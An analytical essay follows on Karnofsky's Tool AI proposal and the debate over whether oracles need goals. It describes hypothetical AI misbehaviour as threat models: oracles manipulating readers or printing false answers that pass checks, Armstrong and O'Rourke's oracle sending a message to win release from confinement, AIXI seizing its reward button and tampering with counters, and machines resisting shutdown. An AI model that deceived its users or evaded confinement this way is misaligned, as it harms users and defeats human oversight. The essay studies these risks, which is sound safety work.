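# Can a superintelligence rank options without having goals? Tool AI and the question-answering utility function

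## The two designs and the question between them

Tool AI is a proposed design for advanced artificial intelligence in which the machine scores a set of options, displays the ranking and its reasons, and leaves every decision to the people who read it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed it in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a group that studied the dangers of machines far more capable than people. A forum post, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reprints the passage. Karnofsky gave Google Maps as an example and claimed that a superintelligence, meaning an AI well beyond human ability in almost every field, could likewise rank options without having goals.

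Critics answered that this design was already known as an oracle, which *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines as an AI whose only way of acting on the world is to answer questions. Some also held that any capable oracle must have a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and must pick the option with the highest expected number. Although the rule would be about answering questions, it would still favour some states of the world over others, and a machine that follows it would push toward those states even if it only ever printed text.

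The argument is older than the 2012 critique. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute had already claimed, in *Dreams of Friendliness*, that a machine which only answers questions still needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky sketched his own design in emails with the programmer Jaan Tallinn, which they later made public (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). In March 2012, *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs* (Muehlhauser, 2012) argued that oracles, with or without goals, are either unsafe or as hard to build safely as an AI that acts freely. Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky later that year. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, still objected that studies of superintelligence typically start from a utility-directed agent. In April 2023, a forum post, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, assessed how Karnofsky's forecast had fared.

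### What each design computes

Karnofsky described a tool as a program with two instructions: calculate which action would maximise a parameter P given existing data D, then summarise the calculation for the user. As a formula, the calculation gives each option *a* a score:

$$\text{score}(a) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,P \mid \text{someone carries out } a,\ D\,]$$

Here *a* is one option from a list, such as a route or a bridge design. P is the scoring standard, such as minutes of travel or years before the first major repair. D is the data the program already holds. The vertical bar means "given", and 𝔼 is the expected value, the average of P over all the ways things could turn out, each weighted by its probability. The program scores every option, sorts the list and prints it. The score, called an if-carried-out score, measures how good the result would be if somebody put the option into effect.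 It does not include how people react to seeing the option on a screen.

A utility-driven oracle takes an expectation too, but over something else:

$$o^{*} = \underset{o \in O}{\arg\max}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,U \mid \text{the machine displays } o,\ D\,]$$

O is the set of all outputs the machine could produce, such as every text of up to a page, and *o* is one of them. U is a utility function that rewards good answers, which its designers might define as the accuracy of a forecast or the rating a user gives. "Arg max" selects the *o* for which the expression after it is largest, and *o*\* is the text that appears on the screen. The expression is an if-shown score, since it counts everything that follows once people read the output.

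The important difference between the two lines is the part after the bar. In the tool's formula *a* is something people might do, whereas in the oracle's formula *o* is something the machine does. Suppose a city asks which of three bridge designs will last longest. The tool estimates 90, 70 and 40 years and prints the designs in that order. Now suppose an oracle's U is the rating that the city's engineers will give its answer, so it compares texts rather than bridges. If a dense page that recommends the 90-year bridge has an expected rating of 6 out of 10 and a smooth page that recommends the 70-year bridge has 8, an oracle that is working correctly prints the smooth page. If U measured accuracy instead, the two machines would agree more often, and they would always agree on a question like the sum of two numbers, where displaying an answer cannot change what the answer is.

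Formal work on oracles uses the oracle's formula. In the simplest model in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), a machine has just received a question and picks one output from a list *o*₁, *o*₂, … *o*ₙ, *e*, where *e* is a message that leads its readers to release it from confinement. Release brings the highest possible reward, so the machine picks *e*. Armstrong and O'Rourke openly assume this result, because they wanted designs that stay safe even if the machine is as capable and badly motivated as possible. The model is therefore no evidence that real oracles would try to get out, but it does show what it means for an output to be a move. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) likewise models an oracle as an agent whose only possible actions are displaying answer texts.

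"Agent" has two meanings here. Karnofsky's agent shares the tool's first instruction, but its second is to execute the best-scoring action instead of describing it. By this definition, a machine that only prints is never an agent. In the broader sense, an agent is any system that chooses its actions for their predicted effects, which includes the utility-driven oracle because it chooses what to print this way. The broader definition tracks the danger better, since Karnofsky's depends on the machine's output channel and so doesn't count the bridge oracle as an agent.

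The word "oracle" has caused as much confusion. Karnofsky knew two senses of it, a hostile AI in a box and an AI with a carefully designed goal of being helpful, and he insisted that a tool was neither. Yet a year earlier he had told Tallinn that he thought of the same design as a form of oracle. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* uses the word broadly. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, an oracle may be a tool without agency or a rational agent that can act only through its answers. Both designs are oracles by that usage and by the definition in *Thinking inside the box*, so calling a tool AI an oracle is correct but doesn't settle whether it has goals.

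A more serious worry is that the tool's formula might contain the oracle's. Karnofsky's program ends with a step that reports the winning option to the user, and Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, asked what that step would have to compute. Spelling this out might produce a program that models the user, predicts how well the user's beliefs will match reality after each possible explanation, and selects an explanation on that basis. The program would then be choosing its output by its effect on a reader. A participant in a forum thread, *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, argued that a tool would normally work out the answer separately from its presentation, and that a programmer would have to join the two on purpose. This seems right for a plain table of scores, but it is less clear for a plan too complicated for anyone to follow without a tailored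 explanation.

### Three meanings of "has a utility function"

Much of the dispute turns on a phrase that people use for three different facts about a machine.

It may mean that a scoring function appears in the code, which we can call a written utility function. Karnofsky's 2011 sketch has one, labeled a utility function. The program builds the function from the user's request, predicts the outcome of each possible action from a fixed dataset, and reports the action whose outcome scores highest. A spreadsheet that sorts mortgage offers by total cost has a written utility function in the same sense, and nobody thinks it has the goal of selling a mortgage.

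Saying that a machine has a utility function may mean that an observer can find some function that the machine's behaviour would maximise, a fitted utility function. Karnofsky granted in passing that one could fit such a function to Google Maps, "as to any set of actions".

Having a utility function may also mean that the system selects its outputs for their effects, as the oracle's formula does. This is a driving utility function, to adapt Karnofsky's adjective, and it is the only kind he denied that a tool has. His 2011 sketch is therefore consistent with his 2012 statement that a tool has no driving utility function "of any kind", though they seem to contradict each other if we don't distinguish the two senses.

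In the emails, Tallinn objected that an oracle might have an implicit goal, such as maximising the probability that its answer is true, and that nearly every AI system contains parts whose explicit job is to maximise something. Karnofsky replied that he had heard this repeatedly and it had never made sense to him, at least for a program that neither rewrote its own code nor gathered its own data. The two could agree that Karnofsky's program maximised a score over hypothetical actions, since the loop he described did so, and still disagree about whether any part of it chose real outputs by what they would bring about.

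LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a reference page on the forum that hosted much of the debate, retells Yudkowsky's argument in a way that shifts from a written function to a driving one. In this version, a machine could believe many things, few of them correct, so some process must select the correct ones. That process is then said to have correct beliefs as its goal, which more computing power would serve, so an oracle might convert all the matter around it into computers. The first step establishes that something in the machine favours true beliefs over false ones, which a written function can do. The step to seizing matter needs a driving function, one that compares the machine's possible actions by how many correct beliefs would result. A very powerful search for answers might lead from the first kind of function to the second, but showing this would take a separate argument. Inspecting the source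 code would not settle whether a system has a driving function, because training could in principle produce one that selects outputs for their effects although no line of its program mentions U.

The driving sense is the one that matters in practice. No term in the tool's formula goes up when a reader believes the list, likes it or acts on it, so the program gains nothing from a misleading display. It may still misread the request, or put a bad option first because the data are poor. But these errors are not especially likely to get past the reader, and someone who checks the top few options against outside knowledge will catch a fair share of them. A utility-driven oracle predicts the reader's checks when it selects its output. If a false answer would survive those checks and lead to a higher U than a true one, the oracle picks the false answer, so checking catches a false answer only when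 the oracle failed to predict that it would. Karnofsky himself told Tallinn that his tool design would still be enormously dangerous, since it would help its user get whatever that user wanted.

### Ranking without value judgements

Even a machine with no goals needs a standard to rank options, so it cannot rank them "without value judgements" if that phrase means using no standard at all. For example, a driver might have three routes: 40 minutes with a toll, 50 minutes free, and 55 minutes free along the coast. These facts alone do not determine a ranking. Even putting the 50-minute route above the 55-minute one assumes that shorter is better, which a tourist may reject. A superintelligence could add accident rates and fuel use for every mile, but it would still need a standard to rank the routes.

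The workable reading is that the machine ranks options by the user's standard instead of its own. A driver who asks for the fastest route gets a different ranking from one who asks for the cheapest, and the machine needs no view on which of them the driver ought to want. In Karnofsky's sketch, a single line processes the user's input and constructs the utility function from it, with what he called a human-quality grasp of what the speaker wants. But a request for the "best" route, or for a plan to reduce suffering, leaves much of the standard unstated, and the designers' defaults or habits that the machine picked up in training have to fill the gap. A machine that takes requests in plain English therefore adds more to the user's standard than a route planner with a menu of three criteria, which adds little beyond what its user chose.

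Getting its goals from someone else also doesn't distinguish a tool from an agent. The opening post of *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* suggests that an agent has its own goals while a tool has someone else's, but then points out that a programmer could give both machines the same function. Both U and P come from people, and the designs differ in what they score with the function.

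### One question or many

An oracle in service would answer thousands of questions, and its objective can treat them separately or together. Write *u*₁ for the credit it earns on the present question, *u*₂ for the next one, and so on up to *u*ₙ. The two possibilities are

$$U_{\text{one question}} = u_1 \qquad\qquad U_{\text{persistent}} = u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_n$$

The longer sum gives the machine a reason to use today's answer to influence later questions. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists, among the problems with oracles, that their responses might manipulate users into asking easy and useless questions. Under a persistent objective, easy questions raise the machine's total, so a stream of them becomes an instrumental goal, something the machine pursues because it helps with another aim. A one-question objective doesn't create this goal, because the ease of tomorrow's question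 adds nothing to *u*₁.

Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the one-question limit crucial even for an oracle that can only choose from a short list of permitted answers. Without the limit, it might give a series of individually harmless answers that together bring about its release. Splitting the work among several machines can bring the danger back. In their example, two oracles each supply five bits of a ten-bit answer, and the halves might combine into a message that neither could have sent alone. They propose settling the first machine's reward and shutting it down before starting the second.

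Some commenters on Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) thought the real difference between an oracle and a tool was whether its objective persists. One proposed that an oracle maximises some lasting measure of good advice, whereas a tool just reports which plans score highest on P. Another described a theorem-proving machine that is hard to classify. It receives axioms and a statement, looks for a proof or disproof, scores itself by U = 1/T, where T is the computing time it needs to reach a correct output, and returns to its initial state after every problem. Someone replied that this sounded like a tool, since the machine has no objective until a problem arrives. The commenter who had described the machine accepted the label but noted that it has a utility function and is in that sense an agent.

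A design can have one of these properties without the other. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* treats them as separate axes. One is whether the oracle forecasts the real world or an imagined one, usually one that its forecast cannot influence. The other is whether it considers only the current episode when choosing each prediction. An objective limited to one question removes the gain from steering later questions, but not any gain from steering the reader of the current answer. The bridge oracle has such an objective, the engineers' rating of a single page, and it still prints the page that recommends the 70-year bridge.

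## The route planner scaled up to general intelligence

Karnofsky and Tallinn's *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* contains emails that followed a call in which Karnofsky suggested that a computer able to calculate how the world would respond to different actions could simply report its results. Tallinn answered that the calculation itself would have to be safe, since a machine might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to produce or test an answer. Karnofsky then pointed out by email that computers had overtaken people at arithmetic almost overnight without rewriting their own code, because people understood the procedure and hardware ran it faster. If people came to understand prediction equally well, he argued, they could program that too. He called the result the Google Maps AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine that can handle any intellectual task a person can). The word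 "tool" apparently dates from July 2011, when, according to Gwern, Karnofsky revisited the conversation with Tallinn in another discussion.

### The program, line by line

On 18 May 2011 Karnofsky wrote the design out as a short program. With plainer names and a little tidying, it runs:

```
1  standard = build_standard(request)
2  for each action in ACTIONS:
3      outcome = predict(action, DATA)
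4      score = standard(outcome)
5      if score > best_score: keep this action and its score
6  display(best_action)
```

Suppose a city official asks for a way to halve traffic deaths within five years at a reasonable cost. Line 1 turns this request into a utility function, which might subtract points for every death and for every million spent. The function reflects what the official wants, except where the program has to guess, such as how much money is reasonable. The program keeps the function until it produces the report, and the next request overwrites it. If a second user asks how to make traffic faster, the program builds a function for speed and keeps nothing of the official's concern for safety.

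Tallinn worried about requests that leave out something important. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* joked about a user who accepts the program's plan for peace on earth, and two years later only crickets are left. Karnofsky thought this danger applied to machines that bring about outcomes, whereas the kind he proposed only reported results. A Google Maps user who sees a route to the wrong town can enter another destination. Checking the output this way protects people only if the display shows the mistake. A user would probably notice that a plan for peace ended humanity, but might approve a traffic plan that left disabled people unable to reach a bus stop if the page listed only deaths and costs.

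Line 2 doesn't use a utility function. It goes through a list of possible actions, which Karnofsky treated as fixed, like the data. But a plan with twenty steps and a hundred choices at each step has 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, versions, and a computer that scored a billion billion of them every second would need about 300 trillion years. Any real program has to skip most plans, so something other than the official's request determines which ones it scores.

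Karnofsky thought that line 3 was the only part that would have to go beyond what people and computers could already do. It takes an action and the stored data and returns a predicted outcome, without using a utility function. The prediction for lower speed limits would therefore be the same whether the official wanted to reduce deaths or increase them.

But the sketch doesn't specify what the prediction assumes. A commenter on the 2012 objection noted that it could assume either that people implement the action or that this computation outputs the action. The choice determines whether line 4 computes an if-carried-out score or an if-shown score. For example, the program might consider banning all cars. If the city carries out the ban, deaths fall to nearly zero. If the program merely displays the proposal, the official may dismiss it, and deaths stay where they are. Karnofsky clearly meant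 the program to assume that people carry out the action, but the six lines would look the same under either assumption. A programmer who used the other assumption by mistake would get a machine that picks plans partly for how its reader will respond.

Lines 4 and 5 do the maximising by applying the official's function to each predicted outcome and keeping the best action so far. They search for a maximum among records in memory, just as a program can search an atlas for the highest mountain without changing any mountain's height. The best score is used only for one pass through the list. Karnofsky's sketch doesn't clear it between requests, but a leftover score would just be a bug that could make the program report an old plan.

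Line 6 breaks the winning action into parts and displays predictions for different dates and assumptions. If this is a fixed routine, as Karnofsky intended, the program doesn't score the display itself and doesn't use the official's function again after choosing the action.

### The goal that might hide in prediction

Karnofsky asked Tallinn which of these functions worried him, and Tallinn named the prediction function. Tallinn suspected an implicit goal of making a true answer as probable as possible. Nothing in the sketch represents that goal, so it would have to be inside the prediction function, which Karnofsky had left unspecified. Tallinn later called this function "a rug" that hid every potential problem, since the program was by definition an AGI.

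The function could predict well without any such goal, just as a calibrated thermometer gives accurate readings without doing anything to become more accurate. It would have a driving utility function only if it compared actions it could take while running, such as conducting an experiment or taking over more machines. Tallinn's test addresses that possibility because it requires oracle designers to explain what their machine would do with a really hard question.

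Karnofsky replied that comparing several actions requires a computer to estimate the consequences of each without performing it, and that human prediction is already safe in this sense. He pictured a mathematical formula, and computers routinely evaluate complicated formulas. He is right about the actions being compared, since a computer can predict the effects of a car ban without banning cars. His reply is less convincing about the process of prediction, which can involve choosing other actions. A human forecaster chooses to look things up, ask colleagues and write programs because doing so helps her predict. The fixed dataset rules out looking things up, but it doesn't determine how the function uses its computing time.

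On 26 May Tallinn restated his objection as a dilemma. The program could be a narrow AI, safe only because it was well below human level at something crucial, such as programming or predicting people. Otherwise it was really an oracle, and it seemed safe because he and Karnofsky were imagining it doing narrow tasks. Tallinn leaned toward calling it narrow. Karnofsky had said that it might invent all-powerful weapons and cure every disease while still being unable to improve its own prediction algorithm.

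Karnofsky didn't accept that this made it narrow. He thought that evolution had shaped human prediction through millions of years of trial and error, which a computer could not repeat, so even a very intelligent machine might not improve on it. He also thought it might be impossible to predict individual people precisely, just as we can't predict an insect precisely despite being much smarter. On 21 June Tallinn agreed to assume a machine that was better than the best human teams at every intellectual task, including programming itself.

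That assumption rules out the narrow option and leaves only the disguised oracle, so the dilemma depends on what "oracle" means. If it means any machine that answers questions, Karnofsky had already agreed that his program was one, so nothing was disguised. If it means a machine that picks its answers to serve a goal, generality alone doesn't make the program an oracle, because its six lines stay the same when the list of actions grows from routes to city policies.

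Tallinn does have a point, though, because the good record of route planners is weak evidence about a program that predicts the results of city policy. One reason Google Maps doesn't manipulate its users is that it models roads and traffic, and has no detailed model of what would persuade a particular driver. A program that predicts the results of city policy has to predict how drivers, voters and officials behave, so it would contain much of the knowledge that manipulation requires, even if none of its code used that knowledge to choose what to display.

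Tallinn and Karnofsky ended their emails disagreeing about probabilities. Tallinn granted that the design was possible, in the way that an asteroid strike is possible. He argued that it would make the Singularity Institute's work pointless only if the first AGI was of this kind, had no side effects and never helped anyone create another kind. He put the probability of this combination at less than 10%, and probably less than 1% once he considered further evidence. These estimates cover more than whether a program can rank options without goals, since the combination would also fail if somebody finished an agent first or connected the tool to a short "master" program that executed its plans. Karnofsky replied that Tallinn's summary wasn't exactly his position, and that he thought it most likely that people working with narrow AI would overtake the Institute's work before any AGI existed.

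### Karnofsky's case that a tool wants nothing

A year later Karnofsky took the argument to a wider audience in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. In it he quoted a comment on his draft from Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, who called the part about tools incorrect but conceded that the Institute had not answered it in clear writing.

Karnofsky's argument starts from Google Maps as a whole, including the map display. It scores routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, shows the best one, and lets users change the settings if they dislike it. He claimed that no single parameter drives all of this, so the program has no reason to trick anyone. His sketch does give each action a single number, but that number decides only which action the program displays.

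Karnofsky then argued that programmers can separate scoring actions from executing them in most or all modern software. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well have displayed its top candidates with their scores. He suspected, without high confidence, that intelligence inherently involves considering and scoring actions before executing them. He allowed that some paths to AGI, such as enhancing a copy of a human mind whose workings nobody understands, might rule out a tool mode. But he thought most of these paths would also rule out the Institute's plan to design a safe utility function by hand.

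He concluded from this separability that describing such a program as "wanting" something is a category error, since neither calculating the best action nor summarising the calculation is an instruction to maximise a parameter. This seems right for a six-line program with a fixed display routine. But programmers could also implement a "user-friendly" summary as a search for the text that users will rate as friendliest, so asking whether a particular tool wants anything is not a category error.

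Karnofsky also answered the worry that scoring requires data and that gathering data is itself a kind of action. A tool treats its dataset as fixed, perhaps with a few safe queries that programmers approve in advance. If more data would help, it prints a recommendation to collect more. Similarly, engineers could run a tool through a set number of rounds of self-improvement and finish with another tool. Under both answers, a person decides whether to act on the recommendation, which slows the process. Neither answer restricts what happens inside a single calculation, which was what had worried Tallinn.

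Karnofsky also claimed that we should expect AGI to be a tool by default, because practically all existing software can run as one. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky listed software that doesn't wait for approval. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture, factory robots move, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that consult them and overlook the rest. These examples count against Karnofsky's forecast but do little against his claim about what is possible, since a car's computer could print the fuel mixture it recommends, even though that would be useless to the driver.

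### A decision procedure run for one step

Readers who commented on the 2012 objection disagreed about whether Karnofsky had described anything new. One understood a tool as a decision procedure with no utility function attached. In the simplest version, the program receives a number for each option and returns the position of the largest, so 12, 30 and 7 produce the answer 2. A more powerful version might receive a whole utility function, a description of a problem or a copy of its own code. It runs for one step and returns the action it rates best, such as turning on a sensor or replacing its own program with a smarter one. Then it stops, and people decide whether to act on the result.

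Another commenter thought this left no room for a new category. On this view, a program that solves one kind of problem by a well-understood method is a narrow AI. If a program solves problems in general, its algorithm must have the goal of finding the action that maximises the utility function it received, which makes it an oracle. The commenter thought such a program would escape if it faced a problem hard enough to need more resources and there was any flaw in its confinement.

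The defender is right that a program can return the best item on a list without any preference about what happens next. The claim that it has no utility function attached is slightly overstated, because the user supplies one for the length of the run. "One step" can also involve very different amounts of computation. Finding the largest of three numbers takes less than a microsecond, but working out the best next move against a disease might take months of internal planning, which the proposal doesn't describe.

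The critic is right that a general problem solver has to direct its effort toward a solution. A chess program also directs its effort toward a good move, but it doesn't plan to seize a data centre, because its search covers only chess moves. The critic gave no reason to think every general solver must search over real-world actions.

A later commenter in the thread tried to support the defender's side with the fact from programming theory that any computation can be written as a pure function, which turns inputs into outputs and does nothing else. Someone can always describe thinking as optimising something, but the thinking need not consist of optimising the world. That seems correct, but being a pure function doesn't distinguish the two designs, because the utility-driven oracle's arg max is one too. It turns a question and a model of the reader into a text.

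Part of the dispute was about the word "oracle". Karnofsky had complained that *Thinking inside the box* assumed an oracle is an agent with a basic drive, trapped in a box. One participant insisted that an oracle is an AI with a utility function of answering questions, cited emails and posts going back to 2007, and declared the question settled. According to this participant, only Karnofsky thought the word usually meant a hostile AI in a box.

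The paper gives each of them some support. A tool fits its definition of an oracle, but LessWrong's summary of its safety measures includes utility indifference, a technique that adjusts a machine's utility function so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing some event. The technique only works on a machine that has a utility function, which suggests that oracles are agents. The participant who had explained tools as decision procedures thought the more popular definition was mostly irrelevant, since Karnofsky meant his design to fit neither sense. The claim about utility functions may well describe how people on the forum used the word, but it can't establish that a machine without a utility function is impossible.

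### Four parts without a mechanism

Yudkowsky's reply was mostly about what the six lines leave out. He listed four parts that Karnofsky had named without explaining: understanding what the user wants, modelling the world well enough to predict consequences, finding a good plan without trying every possible action, and explaining the plan to the user. He called them magical, meaning only that nobody had said how they would work.

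He illustrated the planning problem with A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard method for finding routes. A* builds up partial routes junction by junction and always extends the one that looks most promising. A common variant, weighted A*, ranks junctions by

$$f(n) = g(n) + w \cdot h(n)$$

Here *n* is a junction, *g*(*n*) is the travel time from the start to *n*, and *h*(*n*) is an estimate of the time still to go. The method continues from the junction with the lowest *f*. If the weight *w* is 1 and the estimate is never too high, the method finds the fastest route. A larger weight usually shortens the search, since it favours junctions that seem close to the destination, but the route may take up to *w* times as long as the fastest one. With a weight of 1.5 and a fastest route of 40 minutes, the planner can return a route that takes up to 60 minutes. A 50-minute inland road and a 55-minute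 coast road are both within that limit, and the estimates and the shape of the road network determine which one the planner returns, even though the driver asked only for speed.

Yudkowsky expected any general planner's answers to reflect both the user's utility function and the sorts of plan its search finds easily. Rubik's Cube shows how hard that search can be, even when anyone can count the moves in a given solution. According to Yudkowsky, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and 15 more to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. People did this by studying the structure of the puzzle and writing a program that works differently from ordinary human planning. A machine meant to outdo them would need to do original research and write its own code, so Yudkowsky doubted that Karnofsky could get one by copying a human prediction algorithm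 onto faster hardware.

A search can favour certain answers without having a goal. Weighted A*, for example, gains nothing when a driver takes the coast road. But the top of the list is only the best plan that the search examined, and the display doesn't show whether the search skipped a better one. The point about writing code matters more for whether the machine has goals. A programmer can read six lines and confirm that none of them scores the display, but that check doesn't cover thousands of lines that the machine writes for itself partway through a search.

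The explanation might be equally hard to provide. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could recommend a pawn move, but its reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. A planner might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and people would be unable to verify that the protein folds as the planner predicts. After accepting enough answers they can't check, users would want the utility function to reward answers they can understand. The program would then be scoring how readers respond, which could lead to cases like the one a commenter imagined, in which a medical report comes true because the patient believes it.

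Yudkowsky concluded that an instruction to only make suggestions is just an English description until someone specifies it mathematically. It is fair to ask for that specification from anyone who claims that the design is safe. But his argument doesn't show that the design has a goal, since each of the four parts might work with or without one, and he said that no particular failure was certain.

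### An AIXI that only prints

Karnofsky took up the demand for mathematics in the comments. He applied his design to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which considers every computable world that fits its observations and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI would need unlimited computing power, so nobody can build it. Yudkowsky had praised it as a rare design exact enough for its own author to see that it would kill its users and seize control of its reward button. In outline, its action at step *k* is

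$$a_k = \underset{a_k}{\arg\max} \sum_{x_k} \cdots\, \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \,(r_k + \cdots + r_m) \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Each *x* is what the agent's sensors receive at one step, including a reward *r*, and *m* is the last step. The final sum covers every program *q* that would produce the whole sequence of sensor readings in response to the agent's actions. Each program stands for a possible world, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits, so a program one bit shorter gets twice the weight.

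Karnofsky proposed a program that computes AIXI's best policy and prints it in readable form. A policy is a rule for what to do after every possible series of inputs. A fixed routine with no utility function would print the policy, and another would use AIXI's probabilities to answer questions about what the policy would affect. The program would have no procedure for carrying the policy out. Developers would inspect the policy, adjust the utility function if the policy looked destructive, and repeat until it looked safe and desirable. They would then implement it by other means, and automate more of the process only after many successes.

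Yudkowsky replied that AIXI could not fill this role. Its programs predict sensor readings and may represent the world internally as atoms, cellular automata or something no human would recognise, so they have no common description of the world for a routine to print. The formula also assigns value to the readings and cannot refer to the things that cause them. If developers wanted fewer traffic deaths, for example, they could reward a low number on a counter, but the best policy might then be to tamper with the counter. Yudkowsky considered it an unsolved problem to give such a formula a goal about the world itself, even in a universe as simple as the computer simulation Life and for a goal as simple as producing gliders, the small patterns that travel across its grid.

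Asking the program about a policy's effects would bring back the problem of values. Every action has countless effects, and a usable answer includes the ones the user cares about. In Yudkowsky's example, two plans get his grandmother out of a burning house, but one destroys her music collection. A program that doesn't represent music as valuable might not mention the difference. So the question-answering routine needs some of the same knowledge of human values as a machine that acts, although it can have this knowledge without a goal.

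Karnofsky answered that he had chosen AIXI for its precision and wasn't recommending it as a way to build AGI. He thought developers of ordinary software had repeatedly overcome such obstacles. Google Maps, for example, has limited inputs and doesn't reason as he does, but its route map lets him follow its predictions. Yudkowsky replied that it would be much harder to work out the reasons behind the film recommendations of the winning entry in Netflix's million-dollar competition, which blended 107 algorithms. He expected that keeping parts of his own future AI understandable could account for 30% of the total trouble. Karnofsky's intuition was that the Netflix team had good interfaces for understanding its recommendations, and he asked for detailed examples of software where the tool approach had failed. Neither had evidence about those interfaces, and even a good interface for 107 algorithms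 would fall short of what a general planner would need.

They argued mostly about whether people could read AIXI's policy. Whether a display-only AIXI has a goal is a separate question that depends on what counts as an action. If engineers build AIXI to Hutter's formula and connect its output to a monitor, its actions are the images on the screen, and it picks each image for the rewards that will follow, up to step *m*. That makes it a utility-driven oracle with a persistent objective. In Karnofsky's version, the program calculates what an imagined agent with working controls would do and prints the result. The actions belong to the imagined agent, and the printing earns no reward.

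The change also affects how the machine can learn. The forum comment *Can you be a bit more specific in your interpretation of AIXI* describes the ordinary version as starting with no knowledge of what its outputs do, producing an essentially random one, and gradually learning cause and effect from the inputs that follow. A program that never acts gets no such feedback and would have to infer the effects of actions from records of what others have done.

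Even if Karnofsky's program has no goal, it prints the plan that an agent with a goal would follow. According to Yudkowsky, the policy that collects the most reward includes killing the users and seizing the reward button. The developers would have to find those steps in a rule that covers every possible series of inputs before they carried the policy out.

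## The calculator, and what it takes to have a utility function

Some of Karnofsky's critics held that any machine able to rank options must have a utility function. A theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s seems to support them. It concerns lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities, such as an even chance of a bridge that lasts 90 years or one that lasts 40. A certain outcome counts as a lottery too. Elliott Thornley, in *there are no coherence theorems* (2023), lists the four axioms that a system's preferences must satisfy:

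- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the system prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still prefers X after someone mixes the same chance of Z into both.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

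We can give every outcome a number so that the system always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number if and only if the system's preferences satisfy all four axioms. The theorem assumes that the system has preferences, and it doesn't establish whether the system stores the numbers or calculates with them.

The three bridge designs, A, B and C, last 90, 70 and 40 years. If a program ranks them in that order, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit its ranking, but so do 100, 2 and 1, because a ranking doesn't show how much better A is than B. Adding lotteries to the ranking supplies that information. Suppose A is 3 and C is 1. If the program ranks B level with a lottery that gives an even chance of A or C, then B is halfway between them, at 2. If it instead ranks B level with a lottery that gives a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C, then B is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8.

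Both sets of numbers rate only the bridges, not the program's own outputs, such as a dense page that recommends A or a smooth page that recommends B. To rate those outputs, someone would need to know which ones the program prefers, given what each would lead to, and a ranking of three bridges doesn't settle that. A ranking therefore lets us infer a utility function only over the items ranked.

### A calculator that maximises correct sums

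A pocket calculator is a useful test case because nobody thinks it wants anything. Suppose we give it a utility function that equals 1 when the display shows the correct sum and 0 when it doesn't. When someone types 7 + 5, the calculator maximises this function by showing 12, the only number that scores 1.

But we could already predict the 12 from the fact that the calculator adds. If it really pursued correct sums, we would also expect it to do things like switch itself back on after its owner turned it off, and it doesn't. We can make the utility function fit the calculator's behaviour by limiting it to the sum someone has just typed, but then the function only restates the rules of addition. A function that rewards eights would fit a faulty calculator that always shows 8 just as well.

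Rohin Shah made the general point in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Take any system, and write down what it would do after every possible history *h* of observations and actions. Then define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the system would take action } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a utility function U assigns 1 to whatever the system actually does at each step and less to any other behaviour. The system then maximises U. The same construction works for a robot that constantly twitches and for one that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A. Since every behaviour fits some utility function and not every behaviour is goal-directed, fitting a utility function isn't enough to show that a system has goals.

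Shah considered the objection that a twitching robot isn't intelligent. He replied that the robot could in principle contain an excellent model of the future that doesn't influence its movements. He agreed that nobody would build such a robot, but that is a fact about the people who build robots and doesn't follow from intelligence. He left open whether people are likely, for other reasons, to build machines with goals.

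Shah also made an exception for systems that maximise an explicitly written utility function. He would expect these to be goal-directed most of the time, because a written function has to be fairly simple. Karnofsky's program has such a function, but uses it to rate things that people might do. Shah was discussing systems that choose their own actions, so his expectation seems to apply to the utility-driven oracle and not to the tool.

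In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez agreed that Shah's argument was sound but thought it missed an important connection between consistent preferences and goals. The usual attempt to make that connection starts from the losses that inconsistent preferences cause.

### Trades that leave a system worse off

Yudkowsky made this case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), and the Arbital page *Coherence theorems* illustrates it with an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. A traveller prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. If she will pay $20 for a taxi each time, she spends $60 to end up where she started. A series of trades like this is called a money pump. It is a dominated strategy, meaning that it leaves her worse off in some way she cares about and better off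 in none.

The coherence argument generalises from such cases. A system whose choices cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. A sufficiently advanced machine would not follow them, so we should expect it to look like an expected-utility maximiser. Many writers add that it would probably seek resources and resist being switched off.

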